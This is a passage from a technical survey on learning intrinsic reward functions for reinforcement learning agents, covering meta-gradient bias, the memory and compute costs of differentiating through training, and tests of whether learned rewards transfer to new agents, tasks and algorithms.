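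The harder test used a 5 × 5 room with two objects, one worth 1 and the other −1. Their values swapped every 6,400 steps. The outer loop trained a small network to set the agent's entropy weight based on its recent rewards, so that the agent could explore more after a swap. Each policy update used 80 steps, so the agent had 80 updates between swaps.

Vuorio and colleagues tried windows of 8, 16, 32 and 64 updates, with and without the full sampling correction. Window length largely determined which solution the outer loop reached. The correction seemed to help with shorter windows but made learning very slow with longer ones. Evolution strategies improved quickly at first, then moved away from the solution they had found and did poorly overall.

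The experimenters used only three random seeds per setting and had limited resources for tuning, so the comparison does not establish which estimator is best. They concluded that none of the estimators was good enough to train complex sets of outer-loop parameters over long horizons. A learned reward network would usually be larger than the networks they tested.

### The dispute over second derivatives

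With two or more updates in the window, the factor Aₖ contains ∂g/∂θ, a matrix of second derivatives. Researchers disagree about how to estimate it. In *A Theoretical Understanding of Gradient Bias in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2021) count automatic differentiation, the standard way for software to compute derivatives, as a source of bias. Vuorio and colleagues say automatic differentiation gives the correct second derivative for the updates that agents actually make.

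Suppose that in the two-armed bandit p = 0.5, the learned reward is 1 for arm 1 and 0 for arm 2, and each update uses one pull and a step size of 1. The expected gradient is p(1 − p), and its derivative with respect to θ is p(1 − p)(1 − 2p) = 0. If the agent could make this expected update, a small change in θ would carry over unchanged to the next policy.

A real agent pulls one arm and updates from the result. If it pulls arm 1, the gradient is 1 − p, whose derivative is −0.25. If it pulls arm 2, the gradient and its derivative are both 0. Automatic differentiation therefore gives −0.125 on average instead of 0.

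The difference arises because changing θ also changes the chance of pulling each arm. A small increase in θ raises the probability of pulling arm 1 at a rate of 0.25, and pulling arm 1 raises θ by 0.5. This adds 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 to the average update, which cancels the −0.125. Automatic differentiation leaves out this effect because it treats the recorded pull as fixed.

Liu and colleagues define the correct gradient as the one for an agent that makes expected updates. The second derivative must then include the extra 0.125, which estimators such as DiCE are designed to supply. Vuorio and colleagues instead assume that the agent updates from a sample. The change in each pull's probability then belongs in the sampling correction, where it is credited for the later return. Adding it to the second derivative as well would count it twice.

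Which meta-gradient estimator is unbiased depends on which update the agent makes. In either case, plain automatic differentiation without a sampling correction generally gives a biased meta-gradient over several updates. Liu and colleagues accept that the sampled version with the correction is unbiased when agents learn from samples, but object that its variance is too high. They add that a program training a single agent online cannot restart the agent's lifetime or use data from its future, so it cannot compute the full gradient for that lifetime.

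The same choice affects another error, which Liu and colleagues call compositional bias. Suppose sampling noise moves θ to 2 or −2 with equal probability, while the expected update would leave it at 0. The slope of p with respect to θ is 0.25 at 0 but 0.105 at 2 or −2. The sampled estimate of this slope is biased if expected updates define the correct answer, but if sampled updates define it, 0.105 is correct because real agents end up at 2 or −2.

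With large batches, sampled updates are close to expected ones, so the expected-update gradient is a good approximation. The sampling correction is also noisiest with large batches, so omitting it and using an estimator such as DiCE may be a sensible compromise. The approximation can fail when batches are small. On the 30-armed bandits, with only ten pulls per update, DiCE moved the learning rates away from the local optimum.

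Liu and colleagues obtained a more favourable result on Atari games, where they tuned an A2C agent's discount factor and bootstrapping parameter by differentiating through three updates. They computed the second derivatives with low variance curvature (LVC), a less noisy alternative to DiCE, and the agent performed substantially better than with the same three-update method without LVC. Both versions left out the sampling correction, so the term LVC adds may have helped by partly compensating for that omission. Neither game scores nor a match with the expected-update gradient can show which definition of the meta-gradient is right for an agent that learns from samples.

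### A separate value function for the outer objective

Another error arises when the outer loop uses the wrong estimate of future reward. Methods that tune the discount factor often train one value function with the inner loop's discount and then use it in the outer objective, which has a different discount.

Suppose an agent can earn 1 point at every step forever, or take 30 points now and nothing later. With the outer objective's discount factor of 0.99, the steady rewards are worth 100 points. But an inner value function with a discount factor of 0.95 values them at only 20. When the outer objective uses this value for the rewards after the first step, the steady option scores 1 + 0.99 × 20 = 20.8, which is less than 30. The outer loop therefore favours the short-sighted policy and may keep the inner discount factor low.

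*Debiasing Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning by Learning the Outer Value Function* (Bonnet, Midgley and Laterre, 2022) adds a second output to the value network and trains it with the outer discount. In a small test problem, the agent had to choose between early and late rewards. With only the inner value function, the outer loop failed to raise the discount factor from 0.95 and the agent became short-sighted. Adding the outer value function let the outer loop raise the discount factor, and the agent solved the task.

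They also tested it on the game Snake, starting with a discount factor of 0.8. Agents with and without the second output eventually reached the maximum return, but those with it learned faster. In both tests, they deliberately set the starting discount factor too low, which made the bias more damaging.

Like the lifetime value function, this remedy corrects the outer objective but does not trace how η would affect updates after the window.

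### Bootstrapped targets

Flennerhag and colleagues proposed bootstrapped meta-gradients in 2021 to account for learning beyond a short window without differentiating through more updates. After the usual updates, the agent continues training to produce a target policy. The program treats this target as fixed and changes η so that the usual updates bring the agent closer to it.

For example, suppose five updates take a policy parameter from 0 to 1, and another 20 take it to 3. The outer loop then adjusts the reward so that the first five updates would bring the parameter closer to 3. It differentiates through only those five updates, although the target comes from running all 25.

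The target is useful only if it is better than the policy at the end of the window. Bonnet and colleagues note that all the extra updates except the last can use the inner loop's own objective. If the inner loop trains on a poor learned reward, those updates may move the target in the wrong direction, and the outer loop would then reinforce that reward. The final update on the outer objective may not be enough to correct this.

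Errors in the outer value function also affect bootstrapped meta-gradients. In the small discounting problem, bootstrapped meta-gradients failed in the same way as ordinary ones until Bonnet and colleagues added the separate value function. Bootstrapping does not add the sampling correction either.

### Persistent evolution strategies

Evolution strategies avoid differentiating through the updates, but running a full lifetime for every perturbation is slow. Short windows are faster but bring back truncation bias, because every perturbed run in a window starts from the same policy and the estimate includes only the effects of perturbations in that window.

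Persistent evolution strategies remove this bias by including earlier perturbations in the gradient estimate. The method, described in *Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies* (Vicol, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein, 2021), runs several copies of the training process. Each copy carries its own policy from one window to the next and keeps a running sum of its perturbations. At the end of a window, the program multiplies each copy's score by this sum rather than by its latest perturbation alone.

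Suppose η moves the policy by the same amount in each of two windows, and the outer objective is the total movement. The true derivative is 2. If a copy receives perturbations ε₁ and ε₂, its movement changes by ε₁ + ε₂. Ordinary evolution strategies in the second window would measure only the effect of ε₂ and estimate 1 on average. The persistent version multiplies ε₁ + ε₂ by itself and divides by σ², which gives 2 on average. In the earlier example with a factor of 0.9, the persistent version would recover the full long-run sensitivity, while a five-update window would capture 41% of it.

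The estimate is unbiased for the smoothed objective if η stays fixed while the copies train. In practice, the outer loop changes η after every window, so the current policies still reflect older values of η. Vicol and colleagues call this hysteresis and note that small outer learning rates reduce it. LIRPG has the same problem, since its policy and reward change together over a single run.

Accumulating more perturbations can also add noise. The sum of 100 independent perturbations has 100 times the variance of a single one. To reduce the noise, Vicol and colleagues offer a version that combines the estimate with an exact gradient through the latest window, although this requires the updates to be differentiable. They applied their method to tuning hyperparameters, training a learned optimiser and learning a control policy, but not to learning rewards.

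### Tests with learned rewards

Most of these experiments tuned a few numbers, such as learning rates or discount factors, but Liu and colleagues also tested gradient estimators on LIRPG. They used small random tasks in which η was a table of intrinsic rewards, so they could compute the exact meta-gradient for expected updates and compare each estimate with it.

After one inner update, automatic differentiation and LVC correlated about equally well with the exact gradient. This is expected because a one-update window requires no second derivative of the policy. After five updates, automatic differentiation correlated poorly, while LVC still correlated fairly well. Larger samples improved both estimators.

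This is direct evidence that the choice of second-derivative estimator matters for a learned reward, but the comparison assumes expected updates. It measured the accuracy of the gradient, not whether LVC produced a better reward or a higher extrinsic return. It also can't show how the estimators would compare for a neural reward function trained over a long lifetime.

LIRPG and the lifetime method already have separate value networks for extrinsic return, so they avoid the mismatch that Bonnet and colleagues found. But the lifetime experiments always used a window of five updates, so they don't show how much a longer window would improve the learned reward.

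DiscoRL (2025) and *Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization* (2026) differentiate through policy updates but do not learn a reward. Metoyer's 2026 search learned one and avoided truncation by scoring complete training runs instead of using a gradient.

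## Computing cost and memory

A longer truncation window usually makes the meta-gradient less biased but takes more memory and computation. Both depend on the order in which the program multiplies the factors of the chain rule.

### Working forwards or backwards

The recursion for the policy's sensitivity, Sₖ₊₁ = AₖSₖ + Bₖ, runs in the same direction as training. After each update the program can discard the old policy and data, so its memory use doesn't grow with N. But the size of S can be a problem, because S has an entry for every pair of a policy parameter and a reward parameter. This is manageable when η is two numbers, such as a discount factor and a bootstrapping parameter. If the policy and the reward network each have 130,000 parameters, S has 16.9 billion entries and fills 68 GB at four bytes per entry.

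Working backwards avoids S. Let v be the gradient of the outer objective with respect to the final policy parameters, written as a row. After three updates the meta-gradient is:

vS₃ = vB₂ + vA₂B₁ + vA₂A₁B₀

The program computes vB₂, replaces v with vA₂, multiplies the new v by B₁, and continues back to the first update. It only multiplies vectors by matrices, and one backward pass gives the gradient for every reward parameter. This is reverse-mode differentiation, the method usually used to train neural networks.

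However, the backward pass needs the last update first, and training produces it last. The program therefore has to store what it needs from every update or compute it again. For each update, that means the policy's weights, the optimiser's state and the activations, which are the intermediate outputs of the network's layers for every item in the batch. The memory required is:

N × (activations + weights + optimiser state)

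For example, a policy with 1 million weights takes 4 MB, and the Adam optimiser adds 8 MB for two running averages per weight. If each update's activations take 500 MB, storing five updates takes 2.6 GB and storing 100 takes 51 GB.

### Hessian-vector products

With two or more updates in the window, Aₖ contains the Hessian of the inner objective. For 1 million weights, the Hessian has a trillion entries and would take 4 TB of memory. The program doesn't need to build it, because the backward pass uses only its product with v. To get this product, the program takes the dot product of the gradient g and v, then differentiates the result with v held fixed.

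For example, if J = θ₁²θ₂, then its gradient is g = (2θ₁θ₂, θ₁²). With v = (1, 0), the dot product g·v is 2θ₁θ₂, and its gradient is (2θ₂, 2θ₁), the first row of the Hessian. For a neural network, this calculation takes a small multiple of the computation needed for an ordinary gradient.

Differentiating through gradient updates can take a lot of time and memory. *GradMem* (2026) reports measurements for a language-model method that does this. With texts of 1,024 tokens, the backward pass took about 1,000 milliseconds and 60 GB. A custom implementation of the second derivatives for attention, the part of the model that relates tokens to each other, cut this to about 600 milliseconds and 30 GB. On shorter texts, the standard implementation was the most practical.

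A one-update window can avoid keeping the update in memory at all. The meta-gradient then depends on the product of the outer gradient d and the gradient of each training loss ℓ, which the program can approximate by shifting the weights slightly in both directions:

d · ∇θ ℓ ≈ [ℓ(θ + εd) − ℓ(θ − εd)]/(2ε)

*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) uses this approximation to fine-tune language models. The approximation adds two forward passes but lowers peak memory, which usually limits this kind of training more than compute does. LIRPG could use the same approximation with the log-probability of each action in place of the loss.

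### Recomputing instead of storing

Checkpointing reduces the memory needed for longer windows. The program stores the weights and optimiser state before each update but discards the activations. During the backward pass it repeats one update at a time to recover them. The memory required falls to:

activations + N × (weights + optimiser state)

In the example with 100 updates, this takes 1.7 GB instead of 51 GB. The agent doesn't have to act in the environment again if the program saved the experience used in each update.

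The extra computation is moderate. *Generative Teaching Networks* (2019) estimated that meta-gradients with checkpointing would take four times as much computation as ordinary gradients, but measured a slowdown of about 2.5 times. Checkpointing allowed windows of hundreds of updates on a single GPU, for networks with tens of millions of weights.

*Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) describes REPLAY, an algorithm that saves memory by storing fewer checkpoints. REPLAY splits training into k segments and stores only the training state at the start of each. It then goes through the segments in reverse, splitting each one again until a piece is short enough to store in full. For T updates, it stores on the order of k logₖ T states and requires as much computation as 1 + logₖ T training runs.

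A lifetime in the Key-Box domain can contain about 31,000 updates. With k = 32, REPLAY would need three levels of splitting, so it would store roughly 96 states and do as much computation as four lifetimes. Repeating an update must give exactly the same result, so the program has to fix or record all the randomness in training.

Memory therefore doesn't rule out differentiating through a whole lifetime. But when Engstrom and colleagues applied REPLAY to standard training procedures, the gradients were often infinite and generally unhelpful. They had to redesign the training so that its outcome changed more smoothly with the outer parameters. They applied the method to supervised learning problems, such as selecting training data. If REPLAY were used for an agent and treated the recorded experience as fixed, its gradient would also leave out the sampling correction.

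A less demanding alternative is to truncate the backward pass. *PERK* (2025), which adapts a language model to a long text before the model answers questions about it, runs all the inner updates but backpropagates through only the last few. This saves a lot of memory but makes the meta-gradients slightly less accurate.

Computing time grows with the window even when memory does not. *NoiseRater* (2026) learns which random noise is most useful for training an image generator. Each additional inner update in the window added about 3 GPU-hours to a run of 2,000 outer updates. Windows of one to five updates gave similar image quality, but with seven the outer loop failed to learn a useful rating. The outer learning rate was the same for every window length, so a lower rate might have made the longer window work.

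### Mixed-mode differentiation

*Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation* (Kemaev, Calian and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to compute each Hessian-vector product using fewer computing resources, without changing the gradient. Standard software runs reverse mode twice, once to compute g and once to differentiate it. The second run needs the intermediate results of the first, so the program stores those as well as the ordinary activations.

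The Hessian is symmetric, so multiplying it by v from the left or the right gives the same numbers. Multiplying from the right gives the rate at which g changes as the weights move in the direction v. Forward mode can compute this in one pass by tracking how fast each intermediate result changes and discarding it when it is no longer needed. Forward mode would be slow for computing the full Hessian, but here the only direction needed is v.

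The method, MixFlow-MG, therefore uses forward mode inside each update and reverse mode across updates. It requires changing only a few lines of code. Kemaev and colleagues combined it with two ways of managing checkpoints. Block recomputation recovers the activations of one group of layers at a time, and saving the inner gradients avoids recomputing them during the backward pass. The table shows the memory required for a language model with 489 million parameters on a GPU and on a TPU, Google's chip for neural networks.

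| Mixed mode | Block recomputation | Saved gradients | GPU memory | TPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 371.2 GB | 273.9 GB |
| No | Yes | No | 180.1 GB | 123.7 GB |
| Yes | No | No | 286.0 GB | 168.1 GB |
| Yes | Yes | No | 174.8 GB | 43.8 GB |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 54.8 GB | 46.9 GB |

On the GPU, mixed mode made little difference unless the program also saved the inner gradients. On the TPU, saving them did not reduce memory, but it cut the time for an outer update from 5.13 to 4.12 seconds.

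Kemaev and colleagues' main benchmark covered three problems: learning a separate learning rate for each weight, the initial weights, and how much each training example should count. The models had 57 to 306 million parameters, and the windows were two, four or eight updates long. Dynamic memory, which holds the activations during the backward pass, fell by about 75% in 80% of the configurations and by more than 90% in the best cases. Time fell by a median of 12% and by at most 25%.

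Dynamic memory excludes the stored weights, optimiser states and checkpoints. With models of up to 16 billion parameters, dynamic memory shrank by a factor of 10 to 25, but total peak memory shrank by a factor of only 4 to 6. Spreading the stored weights over several devices would bring the total saving closer to the saving in dynamic memory.

The time savings also depend on the baseline. The standard version in the benchmark already used block recomputation, which slows training. For a model with 44 million parameters on a TPU, the full combination took 0.94 seconds per outer update and the standard version took 1.05. But a version without block recomputation took 0.70 seconds, so the most memory-efficient option may not be the fastest when memory is sufficient.

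Kemaev and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning. The savings grow with the number of layers, so they would probably be small for the lifetime method's grid-world agents, whose policy network had one convolutional and one fully connected layer. They would matter more for differentiating through the training of a language model.

### Memory at the trained policy

Computing the hypergradient takes the same amount of memory however many updates the agent has made. The program stores its current estimate of the linear system's solution and the vectors used to improve that estimate. *BROS* (2026) compares how much memory such methods need for one block of a language model. One method needs enough for about four copies of the block's weights and another enough for about six, and both also need room for the activations from a single batch.

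Penalty methods need about two copies for each network they train, and one version trains two policies.

### How much experience the lifetime method used

For a reward function trained over many lifetimes, the agents' experience may cost more than the gradients. Zheng and colleagues did not report the total, but their settings allow an estimate. They ran 64 lifetimes in parallel and made 200,000 outer updates, each after five policy updates. In Random ABC, each policy update used four steps, so the total is:

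64 × 200,000 × 5 × 4 = 256 million steps

The table shows the same calculation for all four domains. The last column is the estimated total divided by the longest lifetime a new agent could have.

| Domain | Steps per policy update | Estimated training experience | Longest lifetime of one agent | Equivalent lifetimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ABC | 4 | 256 million steps | 500 steps | 512,000 |
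| Non-stationary ABC | 4 | 256 million steps | 10,000 steps | 25,600 |
| Empty Rooms | 8 | 512 million steps | 20,000 steps | 25,600 |
| Key-Box | 16 | 1.02 billion steps | 500,000 steps | 2,048 |

The true totals could be about 20% higher, because the published pseudocode uses six batches of experience per outer update, including one used only to score the last policy. The reward function may also have needed fewer updates than the 200,000 that Zheng and colleagues ran, in which case the totals are higher than necessary.

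Whether this investment pays off depends on how many agents use the reward and how much experience each one saves:

agents needed = training experience / steps saved per agent

If the learned reward saves each agent one full lifetime of experience, the total saved matches the experience used to learn the reward after about 512,000 agents in Random ABC and about 2,000 in Key-Box. The saving could be larger in Key-Box, where agents trained on the extrinsic reward never learned to open a box. If they would need ten lifetimes of steps to match agents trained on the learned reward, each new agent would save nine lifetimes, and about 230 agents would be enough.

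This calculation gives all steps equal weight. If a designer trains the reward in simulation and uses it for physical robots, a simulated step might count for only a thousandth of a real one. The break-even points then fall to about 512 agents for Random ABC and two for Key-Box, assuming the reward still saves each agent one lifetime and works outside the simulator. Training the reward in advance is hard to justify for someone with a single task and no later agents. LIRPG avoids this separate stage by training the reward and the policy together on one stream of experience.

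Later projects that learned update rules instead of rewards used a comparable amount of computation or more. Gaspard used 224.8 million steps, 43 million of them only to score the agents. DiscoRL trained on 2,048 TPU cores for 60 hours, or about 123,000 core-hours.

### Training the reward by reinforcement learning

In their robot-arm experiments, Pappalardo and colleagues avoided the cost of differentiating through policy updates by training the reward function with PPO. Each outer update of this black-box method has five steps:

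1. The program draws 30 tasks and gives each one a policy with random weights.

2. Each policy acts for 2,000 steps, or four episodes. At every step, a recurrent reward network reads the history and outputs the mean and spread of a bell curve, and the program draws the intrinsic reward r̂ from that curve.

3. PPO updates the policy on those rewards.

4. The policy acts for another 2,000 steps and learns from them in the same way, then acts for a final 2,000 steps without learning.

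5. The outer loop uses PPO to make the sampled rewards more likely if they led to more extrinsic return than expected, and less likely if they led to less.

Leaving out PPO's limits on large changes, the gradient in the last step has the form:

E[(G − b) ∇η log p(r̂ₜ | history; η)]

Here G is the later extrinsic return and b is the return expected at that point. An intrinsic reward cannot influence behaviour until the policy's next update, so G excludes extrinsic reward received before then. G includes the intrinsic reward's effect on the experience that later policies collect, so the method needs no separate sampling correction.

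The outer gradient requires keeping only the reward network's activations in memory, and the program limits these to stretches of 400 steps. A meta-gradient through the same lifetime would have to pass through 2,048 gradient steps, because each of the two PPO updates makes 64 passes over its batch, with 16 minibatches per pass. The policy and value networks are small, so checkpoints for all these steps would take only about 340 MB, and an unstable gradient would probably be a greater obstacle than memory.

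The black-box method is simpler than the meta-gradient method, but its estimates are noisier, as the two-armed bandit shows. Suppose the policy chooses each arm half the time and makes one update from one pull. A second pull scores the updated policy, and both methods subtract the average return of 0.5. The meta-gradient for arm 1's intrinsic reward is 0.0625. The meta-gradient method needs 100 pairs of pulls to estimate this value to within 10% (one standard error). The black-box method needs about 80,000 pairs when rewards are sampled with a standard deviation of 0.2, the initial value in the robot experiments. It needs more because it has to detect the effect of small random changes in the reward from the agent's noisy results.

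This comparison covers only one update. The advantage can reverse over long windows, where Metz and colleagues found that black-box estimates can remain stable when differentiated ones explode. No experiment has settled which is better for learned rewards, and Pappalardo and colleagues list a quantitative comparison as future work.

The robot tasks gave the reward network little information. An agent couldn't see the goal's position, and its sparse reward was −0.2 at the end of a failed episode and between 0.3 and 1 for success, depending on how quickly it succeeded. Agents trained with the learned reward to reach for a point, close a door or press a button succeeded as often with new goal or object positions as with those used to train the reward.

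Pappalardo and colleagues also used the same procedure to learn an advantage function, which scores each action separately. The advantage function did slightly better than the learned reward, but the difference was statistically significant only on the button-pressing task and on the training tasks in a mixed set of ten. A reward may therefore not be the best thing to learn, although any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can use one.

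Each outer update used 30 × 6,000 = 180,000 environment steps, about 35 times as many as an outer update in Key-Box. Training continued until performance had stopped improving for at least 200 outer updates (36 million steps), whereas a new agent learned from only 4,000 steps.

### Comparing the costs

The table compares the four approaches, assuming that the truncated method uses checkpointing.

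| Method | Memory for the outer gradient | Extra data | What the agent must allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| One update, as in LIRPG | Activations and weights for one update | None if the program reuses the same episode | A policy update that is differentiable with respect to the reward |
| Truncated window of N updates | Activations for one update, plus N copies of the weights and optimiser state | Little for a single agent; many lifetimes for a reward meant for new agents | Differentiable updates throughout the window, including second derivatives |
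| Implicit differentiation | A few vectors the size of the policy, whatever the number of updates | Enough to retrain the policy and estimate Hessian-vector products after each reward change | Training that comes close to a stationary point with an invertible Hessian |
| Black-box reinforcement learning | Activations of the reward network only | Many complete lifetimes for each outer update | Only the ability to learn from a reward |

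## Whether learned rewards work for new agents

Learning a reward function over many lifetimes is useful only if the finished function can train agents that were not used to learn it. A new agent may differ from the earlier ones in its random starting policy, its task, the actions it can take or the algorithm it learns with. A reward function may work after one of these changes and fail after another, so each change needs a separate test.

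### New random policies

The mildest test is to change only the starting policy, and the lifetime method does this during training. Every lifetime starts from new random weights, so a reward function that suited only one policy would score badly.

LIRPG has no such check. It updates the reward to help the current policy, which is usually competent late in the run, so the outer loop then gets little information about which rewards would help a new agent. A competent agent also stops visiting many of the states that a new agent would visit, so the reward network's outputs for those states may be out of date.

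Zheng and colleagues say that LIRPG does not generalise to different agents, and no published experiment appears to show a new agent learning from a finished LIRPG reward. The closest evidence is the cartpole experiment by Hu and colleagues, in which new policies learned faster with finished shaping weights. However, those weights only adjusted a helper reward, and the task and algorithm stayed the same.

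Even a reward scored on several agents can look better than it is. Metoyer's search scored each candidate on three agents for each of two tasks. The three best candidates from CMA-ES, a search method that concentrates on promising regions, scored between 0.676 and 0.707 on those agents, but between 0.497 and 0.596 on ten new agents per task. Choosing the best of many noisy scores could explain the drop, as with LIRPG's Atari settings. But the three best candidates from a random search scored higher on new agents than before, so differences between the sets of random seeds may also have contributed.

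### New tasks

The new tasks in the lifetime experiments came from the same distribution as the training tasks. In Random ABC, a new agent may encounter object values that no earlier agent encountered, but A is still uncertain and B is still bad. If a designer made B the best object, the learned reward would probably steer new agents away from it. In 2020, Oh and colleagues described the learned reward as general knowledge about exploration, but said it and other earlier methods generalise only to similar tasks in the same domain.

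Metoyer's search used two tasks, DoorKey and UnlockPickup, which both involve picking up a key and opening a door. The learned rewards were then tested on a task outside the training set, KeyCorridor, which has several closed doors, with the key in a side room behind one of them. The table shows success averaged over training, with 20 new agents for each reward and task.

| Reward | DoorKey (search task) | UnlockPickup (search task) | KeyCorridor (new task) |
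|---|---|---|---|
| Extrinsic reward only | 0.286 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| Novelty bonus | 0.603 | 0.006 | 0.064 |
| Selected by random search | 0.867 | 0.294 | 0.298 |
| Selected by CMA-ES | 0.837 | 0.349 | 0.457 |
| Hand-designed | 0.903 | 0.073 | 0.768 |

The two searched rewards performed similarly on the search tasks, where Metoyer's planned tests did not show that the CMA-ES reward was better. The CMA-ES reward was clearly better on KeyCorridor, so a reward's score on its training tasks may be a poor guide to how well it transfers.

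The selected reward may have fallen short of the hand-designed one because of how it handles doors. In each episode, it rewards opening or closing a door only once, whichever door that is. This suits a task with one door, but in KeyCorridor the agent can collect that reward at the side room and then get nothing for the locked door. The hand-designed reward rewards only opening the locked door. Metoyer offers this explanation but did not test it. The hand-designed reward also had an advantage on this task because its designer had specified which events mattered. On UnlockPickup, it rewarded pickups and doors in general and did much worse than either searched reward.

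The black-box experiments with a robot arm showed a similar drop on unfamiliar kinds of task. Rewards that don't refer to anything specific in a task may transfer further. Metoyer cites Alet and colleagues, who in 2020 searched over programs that compute curiosity rewards and reported two that matched or beat published curiosity methods in very different domains.

### New actions

Zheng and colleagues learned a reward function in Random ABC from agents that could move up, down, left and right, then tested it on agents with different actions. They swapped left with right and up with down for one group, and added four diagonal moves for another. The reward was useful to both groups.

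Their explanation is that the learned reward depends on changes in the agent's state rather than on its actions. Moving towards object A earns the same reward whichever action produces the movement. The design did not guarantee this, because the reward network's input history includes past actions. A reward that depended on the action could fail badly. LIRPG's Atari reward network, for example, had a separate output for each action. If the effects of the left and right actions were swapped, an output that had learned to reward moving left would reward moving right.

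If the reward ignores actions, the swapped controls are an easier test than they seem. The outputs of a randomly initialised policy network are interchangeable, so swapping their meanings turns one random policy into another that was equally likely. The new agents are then no different, on average, from those in training. Diagonal moves are a harder test because they produce state changes that never occurred in training. They also let an agent cross the 5 × 5 room from corner to corner in four moves instead of eight.

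### Transferring a policy instead

Zheng and colleagues compared the learned reward with two methods that carry knowledge from one lifetime to the next in the policy instead. MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning) learns starting weights that let a policy adapt to a new task in a few updates. Its outer loop differentiates with respect to those weights rather than reward parameters. RL² trains a recurrent policy whose memory lasts for the whole lifetime. A new agent uses the trained network and adapts through its memory while its weights stay fixed.

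When the actions stayed the same, RL² did better than the learned reward. The policies transferred by RL² and MAML performed well from the start because they already encoded how to move around the grid. Agents with the learned reward had to learn this from scratch, and in Random ABC a lifetime allows at most 125 policy updates. They still outperformed MAML and eventually came close to RL².

Both transferred policies did poorly when the controls were swapped. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to a strong bias towards the original actions, and the two-armed bandit shows how such a bias slows learning. Suppose a transferred policy chooses the better arm 99% of the time, and then the arms' rewards are swapped. The policy now chooses the better arm 1% of the time, so its first expected update is 0.0099, compared with 0.25 for a policy that chooses each arm half the time. With a step size of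 1 and rewards of 1 and 0, the agent needs about 110 expected updates to get back to even odds, where a random policy starts.

This comparison favours the learned reward in one respect. The lifetime method trains on random policies, so its reward function has to help agents that have not yet learned what their actions do. MAML and RL² trained only with the original controls. If some training lifetimes had used swapped controls, RL² might have learned to use its memory to work out which way each action moves the agent.

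Agents with diagonal moves could not reuse either policy, because the networks have no trained outputs for the extra actions. Transferring only the learned reward avoids this problem, but the new agent starts more slowly.

### A different learning algorithm

Zheng and colleagues also gave the reward function to agents that used Q-learning, although it had been learned with actor-critic agents. Unlike an actor-critic agent, a Q-learning agent has no separate policy. It moves its estimate Q(s, a) towards

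r + γ max Q(s′, b)

and generally chooses the action with the highest estimate. The outer loop had trained the reward by differentiating through policy-gradient updates, which these agents never make. The reward was still useful to them.

This is the most informative of the three tests because the learned reward changes over a lifetime. After an agent has tried A, the reward favours C, so a Q-learning agent has to revise estimates it has just learned. But the test covers only one new algorithm in one small room, and does not show how different a learner can be before the reward stops helping.

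The size of the rewards might not carry over to a new agent. A policy-gradient update is proportional to the reward, so an outer loop can compensate for a small step size by increasing the rewards. A new policy-gradient agent with a step size ten times larger would then make updates ten times larger than intended. Zheng and colleagues limited this effect by passing the network's output through an arctangent, which keeps every reward between about −1.57 and 1.57. Q-learning is less sensitive to the size of rewards, since doubling all of them eventually doubles the Q-values but leaves their order unchanged.

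### Agents with different limits

There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that learned rewards transfer. If a learned reward helps by compensating for an agent's limits, as Sorg and colleagues argue, the right reward depends on those limits, and an agent with different limits may need a different reward. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards*, the paper that introduced LIRPG, likewise defines the optimal intrinsic reward for a specific combination of agent and environment.

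A reward that suits a weak agent can harm a stronger one. Suppose a learned reward gives 1 for finishing a task and 0.05 for each step of exploration, with no time limit. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 values endless exploration at 0.05/(1 − 0.9) = 0.5, so it prefers to finish, but an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 values endless exploration at 5, so it never finishes the task.

The planning experiments by Sorg and colleagues fit this argument but do not test it directly. They searched for the best reward separately at each planning depth and did not report how well a reward found for one depth worked at another. A direct test would be to learn a reward for each of several kinds of agent, then train every kind of agent on every reward.

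One experiment swapped rewards between two environments. In both, the agent had to reach a worm but planned with a model that was wrong in one place. The Dark Room grid had a room covering two squares that the agent could not tell apart. With the extrinsic reward, the agent kept entering the room and leaving on the side it came from, because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other side. The Windy grid had a fan that blew the agent away from the worm. The model could not represent a wind whose direction depended on where the worm was, so the agent tried to push through the wind. In each grid, a longer route avoided the problem.

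The reward was a weighted sum of three features: eating, recent errors in the model's predictions, and how rarely the agent had tried an action. The best weights penalised prediction errors heavily in both grids. The table shows the average number of worms eaten per step. The last row is an estimate of the best possible result, based on an agent that always avoids the problem area.

| Reward | Dark Room | Windy |
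|---|---|---|
| None (random behaviour) | 0.0044 | 0.0018 |
| Extrinsic reward | 0.0138 | 0.0335 |
| Best reward found for Dark Room | 0.0895 | 0.0782 |
| Best reward found for Windy | 0.0896 | 0.0806 |
| Estimated optimum | 0.0903 | 0.0826 |

In the Windy grid, the Dark Room reward produced about 95% as much improvement as the best reward for that grid. This is good evidence that the reward transfers to a new environment, but the agent was the same in both. The agent's model was wrong in a different place in each environment, and a penalty for prediction errors helped with both mistakes. An agent with an accurate model would have gained little from the penalty.

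Sorg and colleagues did vary the agent in another experiment, which used Acrobot. In this task, an arm with two links has to swing its tip above a line, using torque at the joint between the links. The extrinsic reward was −1 for every step until it succeeded. A Q-learning agent divided the range of each joint angle and speed into k bins, so a smaller k gave it a coarser view of the arm. The researchers searched for the best reward at several values of k and found almost the same one each time, the height of the tip minus 0.1. This reward helped at every resolution except k = 2, which was too coarse for the agent to use the height.

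Agents can therefore share a reward if they share the weakness it compensates for, even if some have it more severely than others. This may be why the reward from Random ABC also worked for Q-learning. The actor-critic agents could not remember earlier episodes, and presumably neither could the Q-learning agents, and the reward network supplied that memory. An agent with its own memory, such as one using RL², would need it less.

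Training a reward on more varied agents might make it less dependent on one set of agent limits. Zheng and colleagues varied the starting weights, but within each domain they used one network design, one learning algorithm and one step size. The outer loop therefore did not penalize rewards that worked only with those choices.

### Learned update rules

A learned update rule transfers a way of learning rather than a goal. The new environment supplies the reward, and the rule determines how the agent changes in response. The rule that Oh and colleagues learned in 2020, called Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), changes the agent's parameters in this direction:

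E[π̂ ∇θ log πθ(a | s) − c ∇θ KL(yθ(s) ‖ ŷ)]

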